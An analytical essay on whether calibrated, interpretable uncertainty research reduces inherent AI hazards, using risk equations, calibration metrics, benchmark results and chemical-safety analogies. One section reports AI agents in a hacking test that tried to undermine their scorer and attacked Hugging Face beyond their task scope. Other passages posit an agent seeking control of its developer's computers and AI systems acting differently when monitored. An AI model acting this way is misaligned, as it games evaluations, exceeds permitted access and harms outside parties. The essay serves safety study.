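# Does research on calibrated, interpretable uncertainty reduce the inherent hazards of AI, or only support other safety work?

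## The criticism and the research it is aimed at

Interpretable uncertainty is a field of AI safety research that studies how models express uncertainty and whether people can understand and rely on those expressions. Examples of such expressions include a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, a confidence score next to a chatbot's answer, and an alarm in a self-driving car when the road is unlike anything in its training data. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, 2022) lists the field among twelve research areas that could lower existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. It also includes the criticism that this work helps the people who operate and inspect AI systems, but "does not directly reduce inherent hazards". An inherent hazard is a source of danger in the system itself, such as the toxic chemicals stored at a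 factory.

Hendrycks and Woodside end each of their twelve entries with arguments people make against that research area. They say they do not necessarily agree with all of these arguments and include them mainly out of epistemic humility. The entry on interpretable uncertainty includes one further objection, that people should support only work with a direct impact. A reader can accept the point about inherent hazards without accepting this claim about which research deserves support.

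Anomaly detection, the attempt to spot unusual inputs or behaviour, faces a similar criticism. The objection is that a detector might catch an AI system deceiving people but would not make the system inclined to be honest, and that for other dangerous technologies prevention is preferable to protection. The criticism therefore applies not just to confidence scores but to any research that helps people notice a danger without removing it.

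### Four kinds of safety research

Hendrycks and Woodside sort safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and they place interpretable uncertainty under monitoring. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tie the same four areas to an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact, so the equation is used to sort safety measures rather than to compute anything. For example, the owner of a chemical plant can lower the risk from a leak by switching to less dangerous chemicals, which reduces the hazard, by building the plant far from towns, which reduces exposure, or by giving workers protective clothing, which reduces their vulnerability. The table shows how the four areas of AI safety research map onto these factors.

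| Area | Aim | Factor it reduces | Problems listed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand adversaries and unusual events | Vulnerability | Adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Detect problems before they grow worse | Exposure | Anomaly detection, interpretable uncertainty, Trojan horse models, transparency |
| Alignment | Make the models themselves less hazardous | Inherent hazard | Power-averseness, honest AI, moral decision-making, automated moral philosophy |
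| Systemic safety | Improve the conditions around AI systems | All three | Cyberdefence, better decision-making by leaders, cooperative AI |

In this scheme the criticism looks almost true by definition, because anyone who classifies a problem as monitoring has already decided that work on it reduces exposure and that reducing the inherent hazard is a task for alignment.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) classified both calibration and honesty under monitoring, as ways of making a model's outputs represent what it knows. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside placed honesty under alignment instead and credited it with reducing many inherent hazards, but they kept calibration under monitoring.

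The 2022 entry also contains an argument that fits poorly under monitoring, because it concerns what a system pursues. A future AI system might optimise for a "human value proxy", a model that stands in for what people value. Many questions in ethics remain open, and Hendrycks and Woodside argue that a proxy with appropriate moral uncertainty would lower the risk of the system maximising something of dubious value. The entry's heading is therefore not enough to determine whether the criticism is right.

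### What the research consists of

Hendrycks and Woodside's case for the field is mostly about the people who operate AI systems. They compare a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant: if the dials are badly calibrated, workers may learn to ignore them and miss warning signs. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier described the opposite mistake, in which people who cannot tell when to override a model defer to it and cede too much control. The 2022 entry also gives engineering reasons. Subsystems are easier to combine when each one is well calibrated, and low confidence can trigger a fail-safe or a more conservative course of action.

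Hendrycks and Woodside rated each area from one to three dots. They gave interpretable uncertainty two for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability. The other three monitoring problems all received three for importance. The single dot for neglectedness reflects a crowded field, with perhaps about three times as many people as anomaly detection. They still saw gaps, as few researchers were studying calibration in the face of adversaries or trying new ways for a model to express uncertainty.

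A model can express its uncertainty as an interval. In an example from Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024), a forecast high of 82 to 88 °F implies more uncertainty than one of 83 to 85 °F. A technique called conformal prediction can guarantee that such intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. The guarantee holds only if the data the model is used on come from the same process as the data used to build it. Rudner and Toner point out that this assumption fails in the applications where people most want a warning.

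Another way is to state a conditional probability in a sentence. The 2022 entry gives the example of event A having a 60% probability if event B occurs and a 25% probability if it does not. If B has a 40% probability, the overall probability of A is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.39. An operator who sees only "39%" knows how likely A is but has no way to know to watch for B.

Much of the field corrects a model's probabilities without changing the form of its output. Researchers take a finished model, compare its probabilities with how often it is right, and adjust the probabilities to match. Hendrycks and Woodside note that many such methods leave the model's internal representations and accuracy unchanged. Other methods produce the uncertainty estimate itself. For instance, researchers can train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, although Rudner and Toner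 warn that the models may all give the same wrong answer.

Language models express confidence in several ways at once. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to successive pieces of its text, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. These signals can disagree. A model's internal probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse, and most users see only the stated confidence.

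### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if exactly 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so it does not apply to a single answer.

Imagine a model that answers 1,000 questions. It attaches a confidence of 90% to 600 of its answers, and 70% of those are right. It attaches 60% to the other 400, of which 55% are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the larger group and 0.05 in the smaller one. The most common summary, the expected calibration error, weights each gap by the share of answers in its group:

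0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

On average, then, the model's confidence is off by 14 percentage points. A second summary, the root-mean-square error, squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so that large gaps count for more:

√(0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.05²) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

Real models produce many different confidence values, so researchers have to sort them into bins before they can compute either figure, and the result depends on where they draw the boundaries. Averaging can also hide differences between subjects. The 600 answers at 90% confidence might consist of 300 about chemistry, all of them right, and 300 about law, of which 40% are right. The calibration error would be the same, but the model would be much less reliable on legal questions than a lawyer would expect from that figure.

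A confidence score can also be useless despite a low calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong. Its confidence score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

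The model with the 1,000 answers is a little better than chance at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.58. It has 640 right answers, 420 of them at 90% confidence, and 360 wrong ones, split evenly between the two confidence levels. A person who rechecked only the 400 less confident answers (40% of the total) would find 180 of the 360 errors (50%).

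Now suppose a developer corrects the model by relabelling every 90% as 70% and every 60% as 55%. The calibration error on these questions falls to zero. The model gives the same 640 right answers, the AUROC stays at 0.58, and the person rechecking the less confident group still finds half the errors. But the label on the larger group is now accurate, so a reader who would have acted on "90%" without checking may well check an answer labelled "70%". The correction may not carry over to other questions. Rudner and Toner stress that nothing guarantees that a model calibrated on one kind of data stays calibrated on another.

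A third measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy and with how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. The model scores 0.25 before the correction and 0.225 after it. The difference of 0.025 is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error, and the remaining 0.225 depends on the other two components. Hendrycks and Woodside advise safety researchers against using the Brier score as their main summary of calibration because it tracks general accuracy too closely. The expected calibration error has the opposite weakness, since a model can bring it to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, here 64%. Its Brier score would then be 0.23, slightly worse than the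 corrected model's.

Interpretability, meaning whether a person can use the number, is separate from both calibration and discrimination. Rudner and Toner describe a system that reads eye scans for signs of retinal disease. It would label a scan with a 0.1% chance of disease and a scan with a 30% chance as "probably healthy". A doctor would treat the two patients differently, but only if the doctor received the probabilities in a form that made sense. A chatbot's "I am certain", by contrast, is easy to understand even when it is inaccurate. Rudner and Toner think that interface design, data display and user training can make a big difference to how useful an estimate is, and calibration error measures none of these.

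### How well calibrated current models are

Models are still badly calibrated on hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions on which models give both an answer and a confidence, and its leaderboard lists accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error. In autumn 2026 the most accurate model listed answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39%, about the same error as if it had given 94% confidence for every answer. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, so both have improved a good deal.

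The progress is uneven, and accuracy does not explain all of it. The second- and third-ranked models have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%, so something other than subject knowledge accounts for the difference.

The benchmark probably makes models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that several leading models had failed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that the models it tested were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones.

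Other tests give lower figures. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the expected calibration error was 0.067 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, against 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Opus 4.6 had about half the error of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5 (0.141), with nearly the same accuracy. A human tester had the lowest error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a benchmark of written proofs, found no model well calibrated. The best three (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) had errors of 0.12 to 0.13. When the models gave their highest level of confidence, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, so a person could act on GPT-5.2's highest confidence more safely, although the two models' overall errors are equal.

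*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, gives an example of weak discrimination in a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the plain version of the test, the model gave 123 answers at 90% confidence or more. Its mean confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%. In the version with buried evidence, it gave a numerical confidence for 123 answers and went below 90% on only five, four of which were wrong. By the audit's figures, another 22 wrong answers were among the 118 rated at 90% or higher, so rechecking only the answers below 90% would have caught 4 of the 26 errors.

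Outside testers produced all of these measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included calibration figures, which showed that training on human feedback had made calibration worse.

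At least one safety organisation treats calibration as part of a model's risk profile. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, describes a Risk Index that averages six tests for high-risk behaviour. One measures overconfidence on *Humanity's Last Exam*, and others measure deception, resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to answer dangerous biology questions. Grouping miscalibration with tendencies that plainly belong to the model is hard to reconcile with the view that calibration only helps people monitor it. However, the index reflects a choice of what to count and gives no evidence that a better score makes a model less dangerous.

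The remaining questions are whether better calibrated and more interpretable uncertainty leaves an AI system's inherent hazards unchanged and, if so, whether that matters.

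## What makes a hazard inherent, and whether calibration can touch it

The term "inherent hazard" comes from chemical engineering. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", and he published an article with the same title in 1978. According to CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers, Kletz suggested that companies eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them.

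*How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, from NSPE, an American society of engineers, presents Kletz's approach as a response to the 1974 disaster at Flixborough, England, where a chemical plant held a very large quantity of hot, flammable liquid. Alarms and barriers would have left the liquid in place. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* points to smaller reactors as a way to hold less liquid, and quotes Kletz describing his approach as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment".

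*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) defines a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic that has the potential to cause harm. The hazard is intrinsic to a material or to the conditions of its use, so eliminating it requires changing one or the other. For example, installing an alarm in a building that contains chlorine gas does not make the gas less toxic.

Hendershot sorts safety measures into four kinds, which a lawn mower illustrates. An inherent measure is to replace the mower with a string trimmer, which has no blade. A passive measure is the deck over the mower's blade, which keeps hands and feet away just by being there. An active measure is a "dead man" switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. A procedural measure is for the operator to learn to wear steel-toed shoes. Hendershot says that this is usually, though not always, the order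 from most to least reliable, and that most real systems need a combination. In his terms, a confidence score is a sensor. It is part of an active measure if a low score stops the system automatically, and part of a procedural one if a person has to read the score and decide what to do.

The ranking reflects the fact that controls fail. For more than 20 years, workers at one plant Hendershot describes left a heated pipe full of waste after each transfer. One weekend the controller for the steam heating failed, and the waste decomposed and burst the pipe. Investigators found that water in the waste had promoted a reaction nobody knew about. The company added temperature cut-offs, larger relief valves and new procedures, but it also removed the sources of water wherever it could, because the reaction could not start without water.

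Research on power-averseness studies models that avoid gaining more power than they need. Limiting a model's power is roughly like storing less of a dangerous chemical. A model with less power would be easier to shut down and could do less damage. Hendrycks and Woodside say this research could reduce many inherent hazards.

The equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability does not reflect Kletz's preference for removing hazards. If the factors literally multiplied, halving any one of them would halve the risk, so it would not matter that calibration, as a form of monitoring, acts on exposure. Anyone who objects that calibration leaves the hazard unchanged needs another reason to prefer work on hazards, such as chemical engineers' experience that controlling a hazard is less dependable than removing it.

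Hendrycks and Mazeika give another reason when they extend the equation by dividing by the "ability to cope", meaning the ability to recover from an accident. They write that this ability may be zero after people lose control of a powerful AI system. A society cannot learn from a permanent catastrophe and improve its controls, as a factory can after a burst pipe.

### Two definitions

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who take the idea from Kletz's article, call a hazard inherent if it is "inherently or characteristically posed by a system". A systemic hazard, by contrast, comes from the wider organisation or society, for instance from bad management. Hendrycks and Woodside's list of open problems, published the same year, defines inherent model hazards more narrowly, as "hazards that result from models (explicitly or operationally) pursuing the wrong goals".

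Under the narrow definition of an inherent hazard, the criticism of calibration research is nearly true by definition, because a model that gives a confidence of 70% where it used to give 90% still pursues the same goals. Showing this takes no experiment, but for the same reason we can learn very little from the criticism about how dangerous miscalibration is. The criticism would hold even if models whose goal was to cure patients killed thousands of them through overconfidence.

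The claim is only nearly true because uncertainty can be part of a goal, as it is in a human value proxy with moral uncertainty. Another possible exception comes from the word "operationally", which Hendrycks and Mazeika use for systems that fail to pursue their objectives in practice even though people specified the objectives correctly. A broad reading could include an agent that has the right goal but keeps doing the wrong thing because of false beliefs, although the context suggests that they meant distorted goals.

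On the broad definition, whether calibration can reduce an inherent hazard is open to dispute. Overconfidence can be characteristic of a system, since models with almost the same accuracy on the same questions can differ widely in calibration. Hendrycks and Mazeika also include "AI misgeneralizing and aggressively executing wrong routines" in a list of hazards, vulnerabilities and failure modes that directly influence system failures. A model misgeneralises when it applies what it learned in training to situations where it does not fit. A system that recognised its doubt in such situations, and acted on it, would execute fewer wrong routines.

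Hendershot's definition of a hazard includes the conditions of use, so a model's tendency to give wrong answers with high confidence is dangerous when people use the model to choose doses or delete files. A confidence score does harm only if someone or something acts on it, but chlorine in a sealed cylinder harms nobody either, and it is still a hazard.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's own analysis supports the critic better. They discuss eight speculative hazards, including deception, power-seeking and weaponisation, and explain which research could help with each. They mention interpretable uncertainty only under value lock-in, where a particular set of values becomes permanent. There it could help people manage their uncertainty about which path to take.

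Hendrycks and Mazeika do not apply the term "inherent hazard" strictly, however. Their paper includes a risk questionnaire about a study that gave agents in text-based games an "artificial conscience" to reduce immoral behaviour. They list a reduction of inherent hazards among its direct effects and describe the mechanism as similar to an interlock, which Hendershot classes as an active control. If an interlock against immoral actions can reduce an inherent hazard, it is hard to see why an interlock against actions the agent is unsure about, such as a confidence threshold, could not. The two still differ in that the artificial conscience responds to whether an action is immoral, while a confidence threshold responds only to whether the agent might be mistaken.

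### The argument behind the criticism

The criticism is one sentence long, and Hendrycks and Woodside do not give the reasoning behind it. A reconstruction needs three premises:

1. Calibration changes only what a model reports about its confidence.
2. The inherent hazards of powerful systems lie in their goals and abilities.
3. A changed report leaves goals and abilities as they were.

It follows that calibration does not change the inherent hazards of powerful systems. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The table shows which premises the main arguments for calibration research contradict.

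| Route to lower risk | How it is supposed to work | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts on its own confidence | It asks or stops when it is unsure | That calibration changes only reports, and that inherent hazards lie only in goals and abilities |
| The system is unsure what people want | Its doubt gives it a reason to defer to them or let them switch it off | That goals stay as they were |
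| Operators see the confidence | They override mistakes in time | None, unless the operator is part of the system |
| Testers and monitors use the confidence | They find dangerous behaviour, which other people then correct | None |
| Developers train the model to state its confidence accurately | The model becomes more honest in general | That calibration changes only reports |

The premise about reports is true of the many methods that only adjust a finished model's probabilities. It also fits a chatbot that prints a percentage next to each answer.

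It fails when a program uses the percentage to decide whether to act. The model in the earlier example attached 90% to 600 answers and got 70% of them right. A program that carries out every answer rated at least 80% would carry out all 600, including the 180 wrong ones. Once a developer relabels those answers as 70%, the program carries out none of them. The combined system then behaves very differently, even though the developer has changed nothing inside the model.

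A critic could accept this and still defend the conclusion, because the system keeps the same goals and abilities and only uses them less often. So defenders of the first route in the table must also reject the premise about where inherent hazards lie. They must hold that a disposition to act on false beliefs can be an inherent hazard too, which only the broad definition allows.

The premise that calibration leaves a model's goals and abilities unchanged is most likely to hold for methods that only relabel the model's outputs. Retraining a model to express its uncertainty might change its knowledge, its honesty or its willingness to defer, and some of these changes would be unwelcome. If calibration research also made models more capable, the premise would be false, but the change could increase an inherent hazard rather than reduce it.

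### Three test cases

**A medical AI assistant is confidently wrong about a dose.** Suppose a hospital's AI assistant answers 10,000 questions about doses and gets 100 wrong. It gives 9,500 answers a confidence of 99% or more, and 10 of those are wrong. It gives the other 500 a confidence of 97%, but 90 of those are wrong, so their actual accuracy is 82%. A pharmacist checks only the answers with a confidence below 95%, so none are checked and all 100 wrong doses go to the wards.

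A developer now corrects the assistant's stated confidence from 97% to 82%. The correction doesn't improve the assistant's medical knowledge, and it still proposes the same wrong doses, but the pharmacist now checks 500 answers and could catch 90 of the 100 errors.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The assistant has two nines before and after the correction, if all its proposals count. Among the answers that reach a ward without a check, the figure rises from two nines to almost three, because 10 errors remain in 9,500 answers. The gain depends on discrimination as well as calibration. If the 100 errors had been spread evenly over the 10,000 answers, the pharmacist would have seen only 5 of them.

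Under the narrow definition, the case contains no inherent hazard, because the assistant aims to give the correct dose. The criticism is then true of this case but irrelevant to the patients. Under the broad definition, confident wrong doses are a characteristic danger of this assistant, and the correction means fewer of them get through unchecked. Whether that counts as a smaller hazard or as less exposure depends on whether the system is defined as the assistant alone or the assistant together with the hospital's rule.

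Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test databases. The agent is 99.9% sure that a certain database is a test copy, but it holds the live records of paying customers, and the agent deletes them. The agent had the correct goal, and the damage came from a false belief combined with permission to do something irreversible.

Better calibration could help here. If one in ten such databases is live, a calibrated agent would be 90% confident that a given one is not, and could ask someone before deleting it. A calibrated agent could still make this mistake, since about one in 1,000 deletions made at a justified confidence of 99.9% would hit live data.

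An engineer who followed Kletz would instead start by removing the agent's access to live databases. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the same thing under the principle of least privilege, which says that an agent should have only the permissions and power its task requires. An agent without access cannot delete customer records, whatever mistakes it makes. A backup resembles a passive measure because it limits the damage without having to detect anything. A software rule that blocks deletion at low confidence is an active measure, and requiring employees to approve each deletion is a procedural one.

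Calibration improves the measures that depend on detecting doubt, so it ranks third or fourth in Hendershot's usual order of reliability, even though false confidence may be characteristic of the agent. The critic has a stronger case here than with the medical assistant, because the company can remove the dangerous ability without losing much. A hospital that wants advice about doses cannot remove the assistant's ability to recommend them. Some agents also need access to live data, and detecting doubt matters more for them.

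**A misaligned agent can be perfectly calibrated.** Suppose an agent wants to gain control over its developer's computers. Of the things it believes with 80% confidence, 80% are true, and its confidence matches its accuracy at every other level too. It also distinguishes well between plans that will succeed and plans that will fail. Calibration research has nothing left to improve in this agent, but the danger from its goal and abilities remains.

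Accurate probabilities could even make this hazard worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika recall that Volkswagen programmed engines to reduce their emissions only when monitored, and they warn that AI systems could similarly learn to switch strategies. An agent that can accurately estimate when it is being watched would do this more successfully than an overconfident one, which might act too early and get caught. The criticism is entirely right about this case on either definition.

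Hendershot warns that a design can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Water-based paint is less of a fire hazard than solvent-based paint, but microorganisms can grow in it. Calibration is limited in the same way. It can address dangers that come from confident error, though an inherent measure may do so more reliably, and it does nothing about a wrong goal. A real incident can involve both confident error and a wrong goal, and it takes some work to tell which mattered more.

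### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran many AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines why they did it.

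A false belief played a large part. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But after reading the paper about the test, they believed the automated scorer would inspect the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had computed.

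The attack grew out of the agents' efforts to deceive the check they imagined. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who joined the investigation, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents wanted information about the scorer so that they could undermine it. Before joining, she had assumed they were trying to steal answers. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), another investigator, also gives undermining the scorer as the most common motive in a summary of the report, and adds that some agents were looking for solutions to specific tasks or for credentials and shared infrastructure.

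If the agents had understood the scorer accurately, they would probably have had much less reason to attack an outside company. They would still have cheated, but with less effort. Their mistaken belief therefore helps explain what they did and how much harm they caused, but not why they were willing to do it. According to METR, agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

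The agents were right about some things. Those that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that errors in the test had made impossible. The one that set up the main message board had concluded, after several hours, that the flaw it was working on could not lead to the flag. It asked other agents for ideas, whereas an agent with good judgement and good intentions would have reported the problem to OpenAI.

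METR also describes a leading coordinator agent that told other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the machines that ran the test, which would have let the agents tamper with their tasks. The coordinator gave this order even though it recognised that a connection was unlikely, so a more accurate estimate would not have stopped it.

Another agent did decide against a riskier method of tampering with the scorer because of its estimates. It was more than 90% certain of the evidence for the flag it had computed, thought the method would help in fewer than 5% of cases, and put the risk of spoiling its own submission at perhaps more than 20%. This reasoning was sensible, but it protected the agent's score, not anyone the agent might have harmed.

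In the *Brief independent investigation* as posted on the forum LessWrong, at least one agent refused to take part after noticing that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets. It refused because it judged this to be malicious, which had nothing to do with the chance of success.

The evidence therefore suggests that the hazard lay mostly in what the agents were pursuing, which makes it inherent even on the narrow definition, and only secondarily in misjudged probabilities. This evidence is limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week, and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. They also inferred the agents' motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal every motive.

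### Where the system ends

So far, "the system" has meant a model or an agent, excluding the people around it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose work on accidents Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on, defines the system more broadly. She sees safety as an emergent property of a whole sociotechnical system, meaning it arises from how machines, people and organisations interact. A component can work exactly as its designers intended and still contribute to an accident.

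If the system includes the operator, a misleading display is part of the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to this view when they argue for interpretable uncertainty. They write that operators who ignore uncertainties they cannot rely on or interpret help make "the overall system that monitors and operates AIs more hazardous". On this view, better calibration would reduce a hazard of the overall system even if the model stayed the same.

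Chemical engineering offers some support. Hendershot's ways of making a design inherently safer include simplification, which removes unnecessary complexity so that people make fewer errors. He gives the example of a kitchen stove whose design encourages the cook to make mistakes, and says he once worked at a plant where the control room had essentially the same fault. He puts simplification in the same category as using less of a toxic chemical, even though rearranging a control room doesn't make any chemical less toxic.

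A display can also create a new danger. A pharmacist who checks every dose shown without a confidence score may not check one marked "97%". Similarly, early air bags sometimes seriously injured or killed small passengers in crashes that would not otherwise have seriously hurt them. Later air bags inflated with less energy, and Hendershot says this might count as inherently safer design. By the same reasoning, correcting an overconfident display removes a hazard that the display created, but it does not make the drugs less dangerous or the assistant more knowledgeable.

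A critic can reply that moving the boundary to include the display makes it true that calibration reduces "the hazard", but leaves the danger unchanged. Repairing a dial at a chemical plant doesn't reduce the amount of chlorine there, even if an engineer treats the plant and its staff as one system. Similarly, improving the display of a misaligned agent doesn't change the agent's goal, and it may still be looking for a way around its operator.

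One test of this reply is what happens when the operator stops looking. The misaligned agent is then as dangerous as before, so the critic is right about it. The medical assistant's corrected confidence also does nothing if everyone ignores it. But if the software holds back every answer below 95% until a pharmacist approves it, the 90 errors don't reach the wards even if ward staff ignore the percentages. The reply is also weaker when the display causes mistakes, as the pharmacist's "97%" does, because correcting the display removes a source of harm rather than just warning about one.

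Even with the wider boundary, a display still depends on somebody reading it, understanding it and acting in time. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire asks researchers whether their approach strongly depends on human reliability, and explains the question with Gilb's law: "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable." Hendershot puts measures that depend on people last in his usual order of reliability, and moving the boundary doesn't change their place.

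## Uncertainty about facts: when a system should act, ask or abstain

Gilb's law counts against a confidence score that has no effect until a person reads it. A system can also compare the score with a threshold before each act and hold back when the score is too low. This use is the strongest argument that calibration reduces the hazard, because a more accurate score then changes what the system does even when nobody is watching.

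### The threshold rule

Suppose that a correct act gains B, a wrong act loses L, and abstention gives 0. Abstention means declining to act, or asking a person first, because confidence is too low. If an act has probability p of being correct, acting is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)L

Acting is better than abstaining when this is more than 0, which is the case when

p > L / (B + L)

The more harm a mistake does relative to the benefit of a correct act, the surer the system has to be before it acts. If a wrong act does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, then B = 1, L = 19, and the threshold is 19/20 = 0.95.

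Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.97 to each of 1,000 acts. That is above the threshold, so the system acts every time. If 0.97 is accurate, 30 acts go wrong and the total is 970 − 30 × 19 = +400. If the true success rate is 0.80, 200 acts go wrong and the total is 800 − 200 × 19 = −3,000. A calibrated model would have assigned 0.80, and the system would have abstained.

| Stated confidence | True success rate | Decision | Wrong acts | Total |
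|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 | Act | 30 | +400 |
| 0.97 | 0.80 | Act | 200 | −3,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | Abstain | 0 | 0 (acting would have gained 400) |

The two models with a success rate of 0.80 have the same knowledge and the same goal, but one makes 200 damaging mistakes and the other makes none. The threshold is still an added control, but it does not depend on a reliable human operator.

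Miscalibration matters here only if it moves the model's stated confidence across the threshold. A model that states 0.90 when its success rate is 0.80 does no harm, because the system abstains either way. If a model states 0.97 when its success rate is 0.94, the system acts when it should abstain, and loses 200 over 1,000 cases. A low average calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe to use where mistakes are very serious. Safety there depends on whether the model's confidence is accurate close to the threshold, which is near the top of the scale.

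The system also needs discrimination, the ability to separate acts that are more likely to succeed from those that are less likely to. A calibrated model that assigns every act a 0.80 chance of success never acts, so it does no harm but is useless. If it could divide the same 1,000 acts into 600 with a success rate of 0.99 and 400 with a success rate of 0.515, it would act on the 600, get 594 right and 6 wrong, and gain 594 − 6 × 19 = 480.

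Asking a person can be better than doing nothing. Suppose the person always knows the right act, but answering takes time worth C. Asking is worth B − C, so acting alone is better only when p > 1 − C / (B + L). If C is 0.5, the threshold for acting alone rises from 0.95 to 0.975, so a system that is 97% confident should ask. Over 1,000 such cases, it would gain 500 by asking and 400 by acting alone. If the person's time is worth more than a correct act, the system should not ask.

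### Whose losses the rule counts

The rule protects people only if the system's objective includes their losses. If L is zero in that objective, the threshold is 0 / (B + 0) = 0, and the system acts whenever it has any chance of gaining something. Even perfect calibration doesn't prevent this, because every probability above zero exceeds the threshold.

An objective can also include people's losses but give them too little weight. Suppose a developer sets L at 3 when people actually lose 19 from each mistake. The threshold falls to 0.75, and a calibrated model with a success rate of 0.80 goes ahead with all 1,000 acts. The total is 800 − 200 × 3 = +200 under the system's objective, but the real total is still −3,000.

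In the attack on Hugging Face, the agent that weighed the risk of spoiling its own submission likewise did not consider other people's losses.

Calibration can reduce harm that a system causes by mistake, but not harm that serves its goals. An agent that aims to control its developer's computers, for example, could be perfectly calibrated and still do harm by pursuing that aim.

### Why models guess

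Most tests of language models set L to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, point out that a typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, including *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

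This grading can rank the more dangerous model higher. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the remaining 400 and scores 60%. The other guesses, gets 40 of them right and scores 64%, but also gives 360 wrong answers. A developer who trains or selects models by their scores will prefer the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target to the instructions of existing tests. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty is the threshold rule solved for L, with B = 1. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a target of 0.95 gives a penalty of 19. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real-world harm of a mistake, which varies too much between applications and users for a general test. They think even an arbitrary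 target is useful if the instructions include it, since a single model can then do well at every target by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

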